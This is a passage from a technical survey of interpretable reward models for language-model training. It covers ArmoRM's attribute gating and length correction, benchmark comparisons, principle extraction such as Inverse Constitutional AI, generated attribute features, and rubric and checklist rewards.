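Because the gate cannot assign negative weights, it has no way to cancel the scores' shared tendency to rise with length. The length penalty that ArmoRM subtracts from each attribute score is a multiple of HelpSteer's verbosity score:

r′ = r − λ · r_verbose.

Each attribute has its own λ, chosen so that r′ and r_verbose have zero correlation across a reference dataset, here UltraFeedback. The following invented example uses four responses and λ = 0.5.

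| Response | Verbosity | Helpfulness | Corrected helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The correction reduces the correlation between helpfulness and verbosity from 0.71 to exactly zero. Response C stays first, but the short response A now ranks above D, the longest. The λ that makes the standard (Pearson) correlation zero is the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of verbosity, which is 0.5 here. Wang and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks and has no such formula, so they had to find λ by search. In this example, λ = 0.5 also makes Spearman's correlation zero.

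If longer responses are more helpful because they contain more, the correction removes that real advantage along with the bias. It also guarantees a zero correlation only on average over UltraFeedback. A policy trained on the reward will write different responses, whose scores could again rise with length.

The correction also means that the gate's weights alone don't show how much each attribute affects the final score. Suppose the gate gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7, correctness 0.3 and verbosity zero, and the λ values for helpfulness and correctness are 0.5 and 0.4, respectively. Verbosity then has an effective weight of −(0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4) = −0.47.

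### Benchmark results

RewardBench, released in 2024, measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. ArmoRM scored 89.0, while the single-score model that supplied its backbone scored 83.6.

| RewardBench category | ArmoRM | Single-score model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.9 | 99.4 |
| Chat Hard | 76.8 | 65.1 |
| Safety | 92.2 | 87.8 |
| Reasoning | 97.3 | 86.4 |
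| Prior sets (half weight) | 74.3 | 74.9 |
| Overall | 89.0 | 83.6 |

With eight billion parameters, ArmoRM also came close to the 89.3 scored by NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model. Since the backbone was frozen, the gain shows that the 4,096 numbers it produces already held useful information that the original output layer did not use.

It is less clear that the named attributes caused the improvement. The gate's training data included 80,000 pairs on mathematical reasoning, which may explain much of the gain in that category. Wang and colleagues did not test a version with fixed weights, or a single-score output retrained on all the same data, so their results cannot separate the effects of the attributes, the gate and the data.

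ArmoRM scored 66.5 on RewardBench 2, the harder 2025 version of RewardBench. This was the lowest score among the eight open models that *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* used as baselines. Skywork's single-score model of the same size scored 71.8, and GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, scored 72.3. QRM, a later model that also predicts attribute scores, scored 70.7. A reward model can therefore predict attributes with little loss of accuracy, but these models no longer lead single-score models as they did early on. The comparison doesn't include any of the frontier language models of late 2026.

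### What prompt-dependent weights cost

If a reward model's weights are fixed, one short list of them shows how it trades its attributes against each other on every prompt. ArmoRM instead sets the weights for each prompt with a gate that has about 6.3 million parameters, judging by the size of its layers, and takes as input a list of numbers that people can't interpret. A developer can print the 19 weights for a given prompt and see which attribute decided a comparison, but can't tell from them why safety received a weight of 0.4, or whether a small rewording of the prompt would change it. To find out how ArmoRM treats medical questions, the developer would have to check the weights for a large sample of such questions, and an unusual one could still get very different weights.

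Prompt-dependent weights are also harder to change than fixed ones. In ArmoRM, a developer who wanted honesty to count for more would have to override the gate's output or retrain the gate. Gaebler and colleagues, who used fixed weights, raised the weight on conservative argumentation and lowered the weight on liberal argumentation by the same amount. All three models they trained shifted toward conservative positions, even on political topics left out of the training data. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made responses more helpful and more harmful, so a readable weight lets a developer adjust the trade-off between the two but doesn't remove it.

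This loss might be worth accepting if prompt-dependent weights made the rewards much more accurate. Without a fixed-weight version of ArmoRM for comparison, nobody can tell how much they improve accuracy.

### Studies of ArmoRM in 2026

The attribute names describe only ArmoRM's last layer. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) used two methods to examine the 64 components beneath it, two in each of the backbone's 32 layers. The first method calculates how much each component adds to the reward. The second swaps a component's activity between the preferred and the rejected response and measures how much the reward changes. If the first method identified the components that matter, it would predict the results of the second. The two sets of results were unrelated, with an average rank correlation of −0.027. That average covers only three response pairs, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety,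 but it gives no sign that naming the outputs makes the network underneath easier to explain.

Nadaf also listed the ten components that contributed most to each kind of comparison. In Skywork's single-score model, the lists for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity overlapped by 82% to 100%. In ArmoRM they overlapped by 43% to 67%, which Nadaf links to its multi-objective design. This explanation is problematic because ArmoRM's backbone is a frozen single-score model, so its components do exactly what they did before Wang and colleagues attached the 19 outputs. A comparison with that original model would be fairer than one with Skywork's. ArmoRM's gate also leaves it without a single set of output weights, so Nadaf's software by default takes a plain average of the 19 outputs, which is not the reward that ArmoRM uses to rank responses.

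Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested reward models for social bias. On WinoGender, which compares sentences about people's occupations that differ only in the pronoun, ArmoRM showed almost no preference, the least biased result of the five models they studied closely. They also used StereoSet, which pairs a continuation of a short text that fits a stereotype with one that contradicts it. ArmoRM preferred the stereotype in about two thirds of the 242 pairs about gender, the strongest such preference of the five.

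The other four models also leaned toward gender stereotypes, so ArmoRM's attribute design probably did not cause the bias. But the attribute scores did not expose it either, because none of the 19 attributes concerns stereotypes. The nearest one, BeaverTails' safe-or-unsafe rating, covers every kind of harm in one number.

### Concept bottlenecks and the choice of labels

A concept bottleneck is a network whose prediction depends on its input only through a few named scores. ArmoRM is nearly one, since a response affects the reward only through its 19 scores. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) criticize ArmoRM because its attributes repeat one another, its ratings are spread unevenly over the datasets, and its creators never tested whether the individual scores are accurate.

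Laguna and colleagues chose ten attributes, mostly from the HelpSteer and UltraFeedback lists, and had GPT-4o judge which of two responses was better on each. Their model predicts a score for every attribute and a measure of its own uncertainty. It learns to match GPT-4o's labels and the overall preferences at the same time. Like ArmoRM's gate, a small network sets the attribute weights based on the prompt, so this model has the same problem.

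Labelling every pair on ten attributes is expensive, so the researchers tested ways to choose which labels to buy. Their best method picks the label with the highest expected information gain. Suppose two versions of the model fit the existing data equally well, but one gives a 95% chance that the first of two responses is more honest, and the other gives a 95% chance that the second is. Buying that label will largely settle which version is right, and the expected gain is about 0.71 bits. If both versions put the chance at 50%, the label won't help choose between them, and the expected gain is zero. A simpler rule, buying labels where the predicted scores are most uncertain, did little better than choosing at random, possibly because it buys labels for pairs in which the two responses really are about equal.

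The attribute scores became accurate faster with expected information gain than with any other method, but accuracy on overall preferences stayed about the same whichever labels the researchers collected. GPT-4o supplied all the labels, so "accurate" here means in agreement with GPT-4o.

### Leakage

An attribute score can carry information that its name does not cover, a problem called leakage. Suppose raters like polite responses, but politeness is not one of the ten scored attributes. During joint training, the model can predict the raters' choices better by slightly raising the coherence score of polite responses. The coherence labels do little to prevent this, because they record only which response is more coherent, not by how much. The coherence score then partly measures politeness, so a developer who raises its weight will also get more politeness.

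ArmoRM's gate cannot distort the attribute scores in this way, because the researchers froze the scores before training the gate. However, the backbone had already learned to predict overall preferences, and the regression for "honesty" can use any backbone feature that correlates with the honesty ratings, so the honesty score may partly reflect overall preference. The ratings themselves can also mix the two. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), which trains an overall score and attribute scores on one backbone, assumes in its theory that errors in the overall labels and the attribute labels are positively correlated. If so, a response that raters overrate as a whole will also tend to get attribute ratings that are too high, and the model will learn those errors too.

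Laguna and colleagues use "leakage" mainly for a related problem, in which the underlying language model has already seen the preference data. In models that had probably seen UltraFeedback, the attributes were strongly correlated inside the network from the start, and training on attribute labels brought no improvement. The researchers therefore used Llama 2, which came out before UltraFeedback. Using an older model prevents this exposure, but joint training can still mix politeness into the coherence score.

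Some reward models use the full text as well as attributes. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) adds four measured features (length, toxicity, refusal, and similarity to the prompt) to a model that reads the full text. This improved predictions for all ten language models tested. But the text can affect the reward directly, so the weights on the four features explain only part of the reward.

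Sparse-autoencoder reward models do not need attribute ratings. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* presents one that scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, higher than every baseline in its comparison. GPT-4o named the model's features based on passages that activated them, and the names can be imprecise. For example, a feature that raises the reward is labelled "Ethical considerations", but one of the three passages printed to illustrate it is the stock closing line "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask."

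## Attributes that a language model proposes from preference data

A handwritten list of attributes contains only what its writers thought of, and someone may have to revise it for each new kind of data. A language model can propose attributes instead, but if it is asked only what makes a response good, its proposals come from its general training and not from what the raters in a particular dataset preferred.

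Researchers have tried to base the proposed attributes on the preference data. Some show a language model pairs of responses with the rater's choice marked and ask it to explain the choice. Others have the model describe responses without comparing chosen with rejected ones, and keep the descriptions that best predict the text.

### Inverse Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI uses written principles to produce preference labels. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) reverse this process in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, presented at ICLR in 2025. They start with the labels and search for a short list of principles, which they call a constitution.

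Each principle is an instruction such as "select the more polite output", so it names an attribute and fixes which direction counts as better. A constitution is good if a language model can use it to recover the raters' choices. If a model prompted with the constitution picks the rater's choice in 70 of 100 pairs, the agreement is 70%. The goal is the list of at most n principles with the highest agreement. Nobody can search every possible list of sentences, so the algorithm narrows the field in five steps:

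1. **Propose.** A language model receives one pair, with the rater's choice marked, and suggests rules of ten words or fewer that might explain it. Findeis and colleagues use two prompts, one of them asking for bad qualities, because a single prompt rarely produced both good and bad ones.
2. **Cluster.** An embedding model turns each rule into a list of numbers, and a standard algorithm, k-means, groups rules with similar numbers.
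3. **Remove duplicates.** The algorithm keeps one rule from each group, chosen at random.
4. **Test.** For every pair, a language model marks which response each rule favours, or marks the rule as not relevant.
5. **Filter.** The algorithm drops rules that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs or that are wrong more often than right. It ranks the rest by right votes minus wrong votes and keeps the top few, usually five.

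A rule that applies to 40 of 100 pairs and favours the chosen response in 28 of them scores 28 − 12 = 16. A rule that applies to all 100 pairs and favours the chosen response in 55 scores 55 − 45 = 10.

This ranking discards rules that are reliably wrong, though they carry information. On PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated by people from many backgrounds, the rule "is overly general and vague" applied to 23% of pairs and favoured the chosen response in only 26% of those. Its opposite would have been right about 74% of the time. A regression could use the rule by giving it a negative weight, but Inverse Constitutional AI fits no weights. A language model reads the finished constitution and picks a response, so language models both propose the rules and combine them. Findeis and colleagues suggest fitted weights, like those of Go and colleagues, as an extension.

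### Tests on known rules and on human choices

Findeis and colleagues first tried the method on three artificial datasets of 30 pairs each. One dataset had labels that followed arbitrary tastes, such as cats over dogs and lemon over raspberry ice cream. Another had labels that favoured truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the third reversed those labels.

The human data came from AlpacaEval, a collection of people's choices between responses to instructions. The team used 65 pairs to find the principles and another 65 to test them, once with the original labels and once with every label reversed. The judge was GPT-3.5 on the artificial data and GPT-4o on AlpacaEval. The table shows average agreement with the labels, in percent.

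| Labels | Judge alone | Judge prompted to write its own principles | Judge with principles from labelled pairs | Fine-tuned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary tastes | 37.8 | 38.9 | 86.7 | 100 |
| Truthful, helpful, polite | 100 | 100 | 92.2 | 100 |
| The same, reversed | 0 | 0 | 84.4 | 100 |
| AlpacaEval | 72.6 | 69.1 | 68.5 | 69.2 |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | 26.9 | 30.2 | 66.4 | 38.5 |

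A judge that writes its own principles has no access to the labels, so it cannot adapt to unusual ones. Deriving the principles from labelled pairs solves this problem. However, the artificial tests measured agreement on the same 30 pairs used to derive the principles, so they show that the method can recover a known rule but do not test whether its principles apply to new pairs.

The paper by Findeis and colleagues seems to contain a slip. It describes one of the arbitrary preferences as favouring green over blue, but their best constitution, which matched about 97% of the labels, favours blue. If the labels had favoured green, that constitution could hardly have matched more than two thirds of them.

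On the reversed AlpacaEval labels, the principles only had to push the judge towards worse responses. Simply swapping the judge's usual answers would have scored 72.3%, so the result is less impressive than the comparison with the fine-tuned model's 38.5% suggests. On the original labels, the principles lowered GPT-4o's agreement by about four points. For ordinary preferences, then, the benefit of a constitution is that people can read it, but it makes the judge slightly less accurate.

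Constitutions help more when a group's preferences differ from the model's. Findeis and colleagues took 30 PRISM pairs in which people born in one region preferred Mistral-7B, a small open model, to its rivals. Principles drawn from these pairs consistently favored concise answers and raised agreement with the group's choices from 58% to 77%. For a second group, with 80 pairs, agreement rose from 57% to 61%. Both tests measured agreement on the same pairs used to produce the principles.

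Checking candidate rules against the labels was the most important step. Replacing testing and filtering with random selection lowered agreement from 86.7% to 51.7% on the arbitrary tastes and from 66.4% to 40.8% on the reversed AlpacaEval labels. Removing the steps that eliminate duplicates had mixed effects.

Even a tested rule can match the labels by chance. The best constitution for the original AlpacaEval labels began with a rule to prefer redundant information. When the team checked a nearly identical rule on all 648 AlpacaEval pairs, it applied to about 47 and favoured the chosen response in only 44.7% of those. The larger check used a different model, so the comparison is imperfect, but 65 pairs are clearly few for choosing among many candidate rules. Findeis and colleagues also stress that raters may not have used a rule that matches their labels.

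### Better principles from labelled pairs

Principles drawn from single preference pairs are often too narrow. When Henneking and Beger (2025) ran the algorithm in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, one proposed principle was to select the response that "engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq", a hot sauce. They rewrote the prompt to ask for more general principles and kept the most central principle in each cluster instead of a random one. In a second version, they also grouped similar pairs and asked for principles that explained several choices at once.

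On UltraFeedback pairs with clearly different ratings, the first version raised agreement from 71.2% to 73.8%, and the second raised it to 76.2%. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, neither version changed agreement from the original 60.7% by more than 0.1 points. An irrelevant constitution, with rules such as preferring cats to dogs, reached 56.6% agreement on the same data, so the extracted principles added only about four points.

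*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly narrow rules can overfit. In one run on AlpacaEval, the median principle applied to 0.4% of the training pairs (about two pairs), and median accuracy was 100%. On new pairs, the median principle never applied, and average accuracy was 59%.

The revised algorithm, ICAI+, tries each candidate rule on up to 100 labelled pairs and drops it early if it rarely applies or is barely better than chance. If a rule is only moderately accurate, a language model rewrites it after seeing pairs where the rule worked and pairs where it failed. The rewritten rules apply more widely and often include exceptions. One favours whichever response gives "the most correct and complete essential information", except where too much detail gets in the way of accuracy.

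| How the principles decide a pair | Original algorithm | ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads them and chooses | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Each principle gets one vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |

These are average accuracies on new pairs over three datasets and six language models. Better principles helped the simple vote much more than the language model. The vote uses only the principles, while a language model can also use its own preferences to fill gaps in a poor list. Clifford and colleagues also found that different models often apply the same principle differently.

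Other variants generate the candidates differently. Clifford and colleagues mention Democratic ICAI (2026), in which simulated personas debate the principles, and *What's In My Human Feedback* (2025), which uses a sparse autoencoder to find the candidates. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) builds one shared bank of criteria by asking what distinguishes two responses. The paper reports that this question produced sharper criteria than asking what makes a good response.

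Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, derive criteria from only 70 labelled pairs. A language model proposes criteria for one pair and uses them to judge the two responses. If it picks the response the rater rejected, it revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times. The team then selects a varied set of about 60 criteria and groups them under five headings.

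To avoid near-duplicates, Xie and colleagues choose the set with the highest coding rate. If the matrix E holds the embeddings of m criteria, the coding rate is

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²m)),

where ε is a tolerance, set to 0.5, and I is the identity matrix. With embeddings of length 1, a single criterion has a rate of 0.80. Adding an exact copy leaves the rate at 0.80, while adding a criterion whose embedding is at right angles to the first raises it to 1.10. The formula rewards difference in meaning, not usefulness, so it relies on the earlier check against the label to remove bad criteria.

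Xie and colleagues compared their criteria with those of Inverse Constitutional AI on four reward-model benchmarks. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, average accuracy was 82.5% without criteria, 83.5% with Inverse Constitutional AI's criteria and 86.3% with theirs. Nearly all of the gap between the two methods came from one benchmark, JudgeBench. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, both methods averaged about 84.5%.

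Careful selection of the criteria accounts for only part of the gain. On RewardBench 2, Qwen3-32B scored 75.6% without criteria, 79.1% with criteria chosen at random from the candidates, and 82.3% with the full method. Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% with the criteria, compared with 78.2% for a Skywork reward model fine-tuned from the same network on 26 million pairs. But Skywork's best model of similar size, built on Llama, scored 86.5%.

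### Dataset Featurization

Attributes chosen for how well they match the labels can reflect the raters' biases or chance patterns in their choices. Bravansky and colleagues therefore choose attributes without comparing preferred and rejected responses. Their method, Dataset Featurization, looks for yes-or-no features that help a language model reconstruct a set of texts.

For HH-RLHF and SHP, the researchers drew 1,000 responses from each dataset. GPT-4o compared each response with five others and listed five features that set it apart, which gave 5,000 candidate features per dataset. Clustering reduced these to 1,000. GPT-4o then judged which features each response had, and the researchers dropped any feature found in fewer than 5% of responses.

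The last stage selects 50 features using perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word or word fragment as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Llama 3.1 8B receives a list of the features that are true of a response and predicts the response's text. At each step, the algorithm keeps the features it has already chosen and adds the one that lowers average perplexity the most.

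Suppose one feature is true of 10% of responses and lowers their perplexity from 12 to 10, so the average over all responses falls by 0.2. Another feature is true of 60% of responses and lowers their perplexity from 12 to 11.5, so the average falls by 0.3. The algorithm picks the more common feature first, even though that feature lowers perplexity less for each response that has it.

This procedure does not check whether a feature separates preferred from rejected responses. Before the weights are fitted, it uses the preference labels only once, to select 1,000 responses that raters preferred. If nearly all preferred responses are on topic, "is on topic" will not distinguish them from one another, so GPT-4o is unlikely to propose it, even if many rejected responses are off topic.

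Reconstruction also favours features that are visible in the wording. Knowing that a response is a numbered list helps a model predict its text, but knowing that its claims are true may help very little. The 50 features for HH-RLHF include "uses a colon to introduce content" and "uses future tense", but none covers factual correctness, which is one of the 14 handwritten attributes.

The method also does not keep the raters' biases out of the reward model. The attribute list for HH-RLHF includes "is longer and more detailed", and a regression on the preference labels sets the weights. If the raters favoured length for its own sake, the regression can learn to reward it.

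### Generated and handwritten attributes compared

Bravansky and colleagues built reward models from these features as they had from the 14 handwritten attributes, and left out features whose ratings hardly varied. Accuracy is the share of human choices that each model predicted, and the win rate is again measured against randomly drawn responses.

| Attributes | HH-RLHF accuracy | HH-RLHF win rate | SHP accuracy | SHP win rate |
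|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 handwritten | 68.9% | 81% | 65.9% | 56.2% |
| 5 generated | 63.6% | 83% | 61.9% | 65.1% |
| 14 generated | 65.5% | 82% | 65.8% | 68.5% |
| 50 generated | 68.1% | 80% | 67.9% | 55% |

When the lists were the same length, the handwritten one was 3.4 points more accurate than the generated one on HH-RLHF and about as accurate on SHP. With 50 features, the generated list was nearly as accurate as the handwritten one on HH-RLHF and two points more accurate on SHP. Automating the list therefore loses little accuracy if the developer can score more features.

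On SHP, as on HH-RLHF, the longest list of features did not select the best responses. The win rate rose slightly from 5 features to 14, then dropped to 55% with 50, although accuracy was highest with 50. Weights that predict preferences among people's Reddit replies may not suit the small language model's responses in the win-rate test.

Bravansky and colleagues' results show that attributes chosen without labels can compete with handwritten ones. They did not test a list chosen with the help of labels on the same data, so their results don't show whether ignoring the labels helped.

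Wojtowicz and colleagues also propose attributes without labels, but they start from a choice between two options. A language model writes reasons for choosing each option, and later prompts condense the reasons into named dimensions. Because the model has to argue for each option, its proposals are more likely to concern quality than incidental wording.

For chatbot responses, 15 such dimensions captured only 6% of the variation in the differences between the responses' embeddings, compared with 14% to 17% for moral dilemmas, films and wines. These percentages measure how texts differ, not what people choose, so the low figure does not mean the dimensions predict preferences badly. In experiments on dilemmas and films, with about 450 people each, models restricted to the discovered dimensions predicted new choices better than models restricted to random ones. The researchers ran no such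 experiment on chatbot responses.

### How each method can go wrong

Each way of proposing attributes could produce a poor one. The table gives invented examples for the earlier question about how to sleep better, assuming the rater chose the long plan over the single sentence of advice.

| Method | Too narrow | Too vague | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a model what makes a good answer | "Recommends a regular bedtime" | "Is helpful" | "Is clear" and "is easy to understand" |
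| Show it the labelled pair | "Suggests seeing a clinician about sleep" | "Offers a better plan" | "Gives more steps" and "is more detailed" |
| Select by reconstruction | "Mentions caffeine" | "Uses informative language" | "Has headings" and "is divided into sections" |

Narrow attributes are the easiest to catch, because a frequency threshold removes any that apply to only a few responses. The threshold fails for narrow attributes that describe something a response lacks. For example, "lacks any mention of caffeine" would pass because it is true of almost every response to questions about other topics. This probably explains why the HH-RLHF list includes "lacks detailed descriptions of olive oil benefits".

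Clustering removes many redundant attributes but not all. One of Findeis and colleagues' constitutions lists both "the correct and expected information" and "the correct and factual information" as desirable. The harm from this repetition depends on how the attributes are combined. A simple vote counts the repeated quality twice, while a regression can split the weight between the two attributes. Splitting the weight does little harm to the regression's predictions but makes each attribute look less important than it is.

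Vague attributes are the hardest to detect because they can score very well when tested on labelled pairs. To decide which response "offers a better plan", the scorer has to judge each response as a whole, and a capable model's overall judgment often agrees with the raters'. The attribute would then score highly and be added to the list without explaining why the raters preferred one response to the other.

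## Rubrics and checklists generated for each prompt

An attribute that applies to every prompt has to be general, so the scorer must rely more on its own knowledge. For example, it has to know the relevant medicine to rate a medical answer for factual correctness. A rubric lists criteria for a single prompt, so it can include the relevant facts. One published rubric, for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours, includes the criterion that the response recommends about 150 mEq (a unit of dose). The language model that marks responses against the rubric, called the judge, can check this without knowing how to treat acidosis.

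*RubricRAG* (2026) tested human-written rubrics at several levels of detail and found that criteria written for the individual question distinguished good responses from bad ones most accurately.

Rubrics also extend a kind of training that works well in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run tests on code. Most questions can't be checked this way. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, treat a checkable answer as a rubric with one criterion and apply the same training to questions whose answers must meet several criteria. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), rubrics can help even when a program can check the final answer, because a correct answer may rest on bad reasoning.

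### The rubric reward formula

The judge usually answers yes or no for each criterion. Write w_k for the weight of criterion k, and let g_k be 1 if the criterion is true of the response and 0 if it is not. Criteria with positive weights describe good qualities, and criteria with negative weights describe faults. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as

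R = (Σ₊ w_k g_k + Σ₋ |w_k| (1 − g_k)) / Σ |w_k|,

where Σ₊ runs over the criteria with positive weights, Σ₋ over those with negative weights, and Σ over all of them. A response earns a criterion's weight by showing a good quality or avoiding a fault, and the reward is the share of the total weight that it earns.

Suppose a rubric gives two criteria weights of 5 and 3, and a fault a weight of −2. A response that meets the first criterion, misses the second and avoids the fault earns 5 + 0 + 2 out of 10, so its reward is 0.7. If it committed the fault, its reward would be 0.5. An empty response would still earn 0.2 for avoiding the fault.

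*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) instead subtracts the weight of each fault in the response and divides by the sum of the positive weights alone. The response that earned 0.7 then scores 5/8, or 0.625, and an empty response scores 0.

This choice often makes no difference to training. Most of the projects described below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Responses with positive results become more likely. Rewards of 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 become 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Under the other formula, the same four responses score 0.625, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.125, which give the same results. The choice matters when a developer compares scores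 across prompts, for instance to discard every response below a cutoff.

Under GRPO, a criterion also has no effect when every response in the group meets it, because it adds the same amount to each reward.

### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, used two OpenAI models to write rubrics, GPT-4o for about 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini for about 20,000 science questions. The models saw each question with a reference answer and wrote an average of 7.5 criteria per question, labelling each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. They intended pitfall criteria to describe the absence of a fault, so that a response scores higher by meeting them.

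The policy, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 responses to each prompt. GPT-4o-mini judged them, and GRPO updated the policy over 300 steps. In the main baselines, the judge gave each response a single rating from 1 to 10 instead of using the rubric, either with or without the reference answer.

The researchers tested the medical models on HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health conversations graded with rubrics written by physicians. The best rubric reward beat the plain rating by up to 31% on HealthBench and by about 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Both figures are relative, so the gains in percentage points are smaller. HealthBench may also favour a model that has practised meeting rubric criteria, a bias that does not affect the smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond.

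A further experiment helps explain the gain. The researchers trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, judge sees reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric, writer does not see reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric, writer sees reference answer | 35.9% |

Compared with the plain rating, a reference answer alone added 7.8 points, a rubric alone added 8.1, and both together added 12. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric reward significantly outperforms a rating that uses the reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points. Rubrics written by physicians led to a score of 34.8%, close to the score from the best generated rubrics.

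The reference answer also mattered more than which model wrote the rubrics. Without it, rubrics from six models led to scores between 31.1% and 34.2%. Including it raised the score for o3-mini's rubrics from 32.4% to 35.9%.

### Reinforcement learning from checklist feedback

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) generated checklists without using reference answers. They took 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots and had four small Qwen models respond to each. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, was then given each instruction with its responses and wrote yes-or-no questions covering the ways a response could fail, each with an importance weight from 0 to 100. For the request to write a sentence with the word "dense", the questions are whether the text contains the word (weight 100) and whether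 it is a coherent, grammatical sentence (weight 75).

The trained policy did better when the writer model saw imperfect responses as well as the instruction. When the writer saw only the instruction, the policy met every constraint in 72.8% of cases on FollowBench, a test of following detailed instructions, compared with 75.3% for the full method. The policy trained without those responses also averaged slightly below the untrained policy on IFEval, a similar test.

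The same 72-billion-parameter model judged the responses. It scored each response from 0 to 100 on each checklist item, and the researchers averaged 25 scores per item to reduce noise. Language models are poor at tasks like counting letters, so the judge model also wrote a program for each item that a program could check exactly. The researchers averaged the program's result with the judge's score. Grading took about four days on eight H100 processors.

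The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with direct preference optimization (DPO), which is simpler than GRPO and trains a policy on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Before training, the model wrote two responses to each instruction. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one checklist item and labelled the response with the higher weighted average score as preferred. For comparison, they also labelled pairs with two reward models, ArmoRM and a 27-billion-parameter model from Skywork, and with the same judge without a checklist.

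| Source of the labels | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Judge with checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Judge without checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |

InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a response meets stated requirements, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval test general helpfulness. Only the checklists improved every score, but Skywork's reward model did better on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval. The claim in the paper's title therefore holds for following detailed instructions, but not for chatbot quality in general.

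The comparison between the two judges is stronger evidence for decomposition than the 2023 tests of compositional preference models, where the extra attributes improved results by no more than the margin of error. Here the same model gave 25 scores in both cases, and the checklist improved the result on all four tests. Some of the gain came from the programs, but without them the FollowBench score was still 73.8, which is 3.5 points higher than the score without a checklist.

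Checklist scores predicted preferences less accurately than ArmoRM, even though training on them produced a better policy for detailed instructions. On RewardBench they trailed ArmoRM in three of four categories, scoring 71.4 against 90.5 on safety.

### Writing rubrics at scale

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, generated rubrics for about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, instruction following and chat. Their medical and writing rubrics average more than 30 criteria each. The team, led from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, built each rubric in three stages:

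1. **Draft.** A language model writes criteria from the prompt, a sample response and a list of principles, such as testing only one thing per criterion. The sample response keeps the criteria from becoming generic.
2. **Merge.** Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, write drafts, and a model combines them and removes duplicates.
3. **Make harder.** A model compares two of the highest-scoring responses with the rubric and adds criteria for strengths that the rubric misses. "Is the code correct?" might become a check that the code handles unusual inputs efficiently.

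The final stage keeps the reward informative when all responses are good. Even a strong open model, Qwen3-235B, scored only about 0.6 on the finished rubrics.

The team trained Qwen3-14B-Base on rubrics from each version of the process. The policy scored 60.9 on HealthBench with rubrics from a single GPT-5.1 prompt. Adding the sample response and principles raised the score to 63.8, merging raised it to 65.0, and the harder criteria raised it to 66.2.

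Li and colleagues also rewrote the rubrics for Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions, which raised the HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1. Much of that gain probably came from using newer models to write the rubrics, since GPT-5.1's simplest rubrics had already given a score of 60.9, though on a different set of questions.

The best model first imitated high-scoring responses from GPT-5.1 and then trained on the rubric reward. It scored 69.3 on HealthBench, ahead of the 67.2 reported for GPT-5, a much larger model from 2025. The version trained on science scored 58.5 on GPQA-Diamond, where GPT-5 scored 85.7. Rubric training can evidently teach a small model to include what graders look for in a health answer without closing the gap with GPT-5 in knowledge or reasoning.

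Criteria that describe faults have proved less useful. Adding them lowered Li and colleagues' HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2, which they attribute to judges' low accuracy on such criteria. In a similar test by Gunjal and colleagues, leaving out these criteria, which they call pitfalls, made no difference. Inconsistent wording may be part of the reason. One of their published science pitfalls says the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something, so a good answer satisfies it. The pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric begins "Does not mention the risks", so an answer satisfies it by leaving them out. If the judge read that pitfall literally, a formula that rewards satisfied pitfalls would reward the omission.

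### Revising rubrics during training

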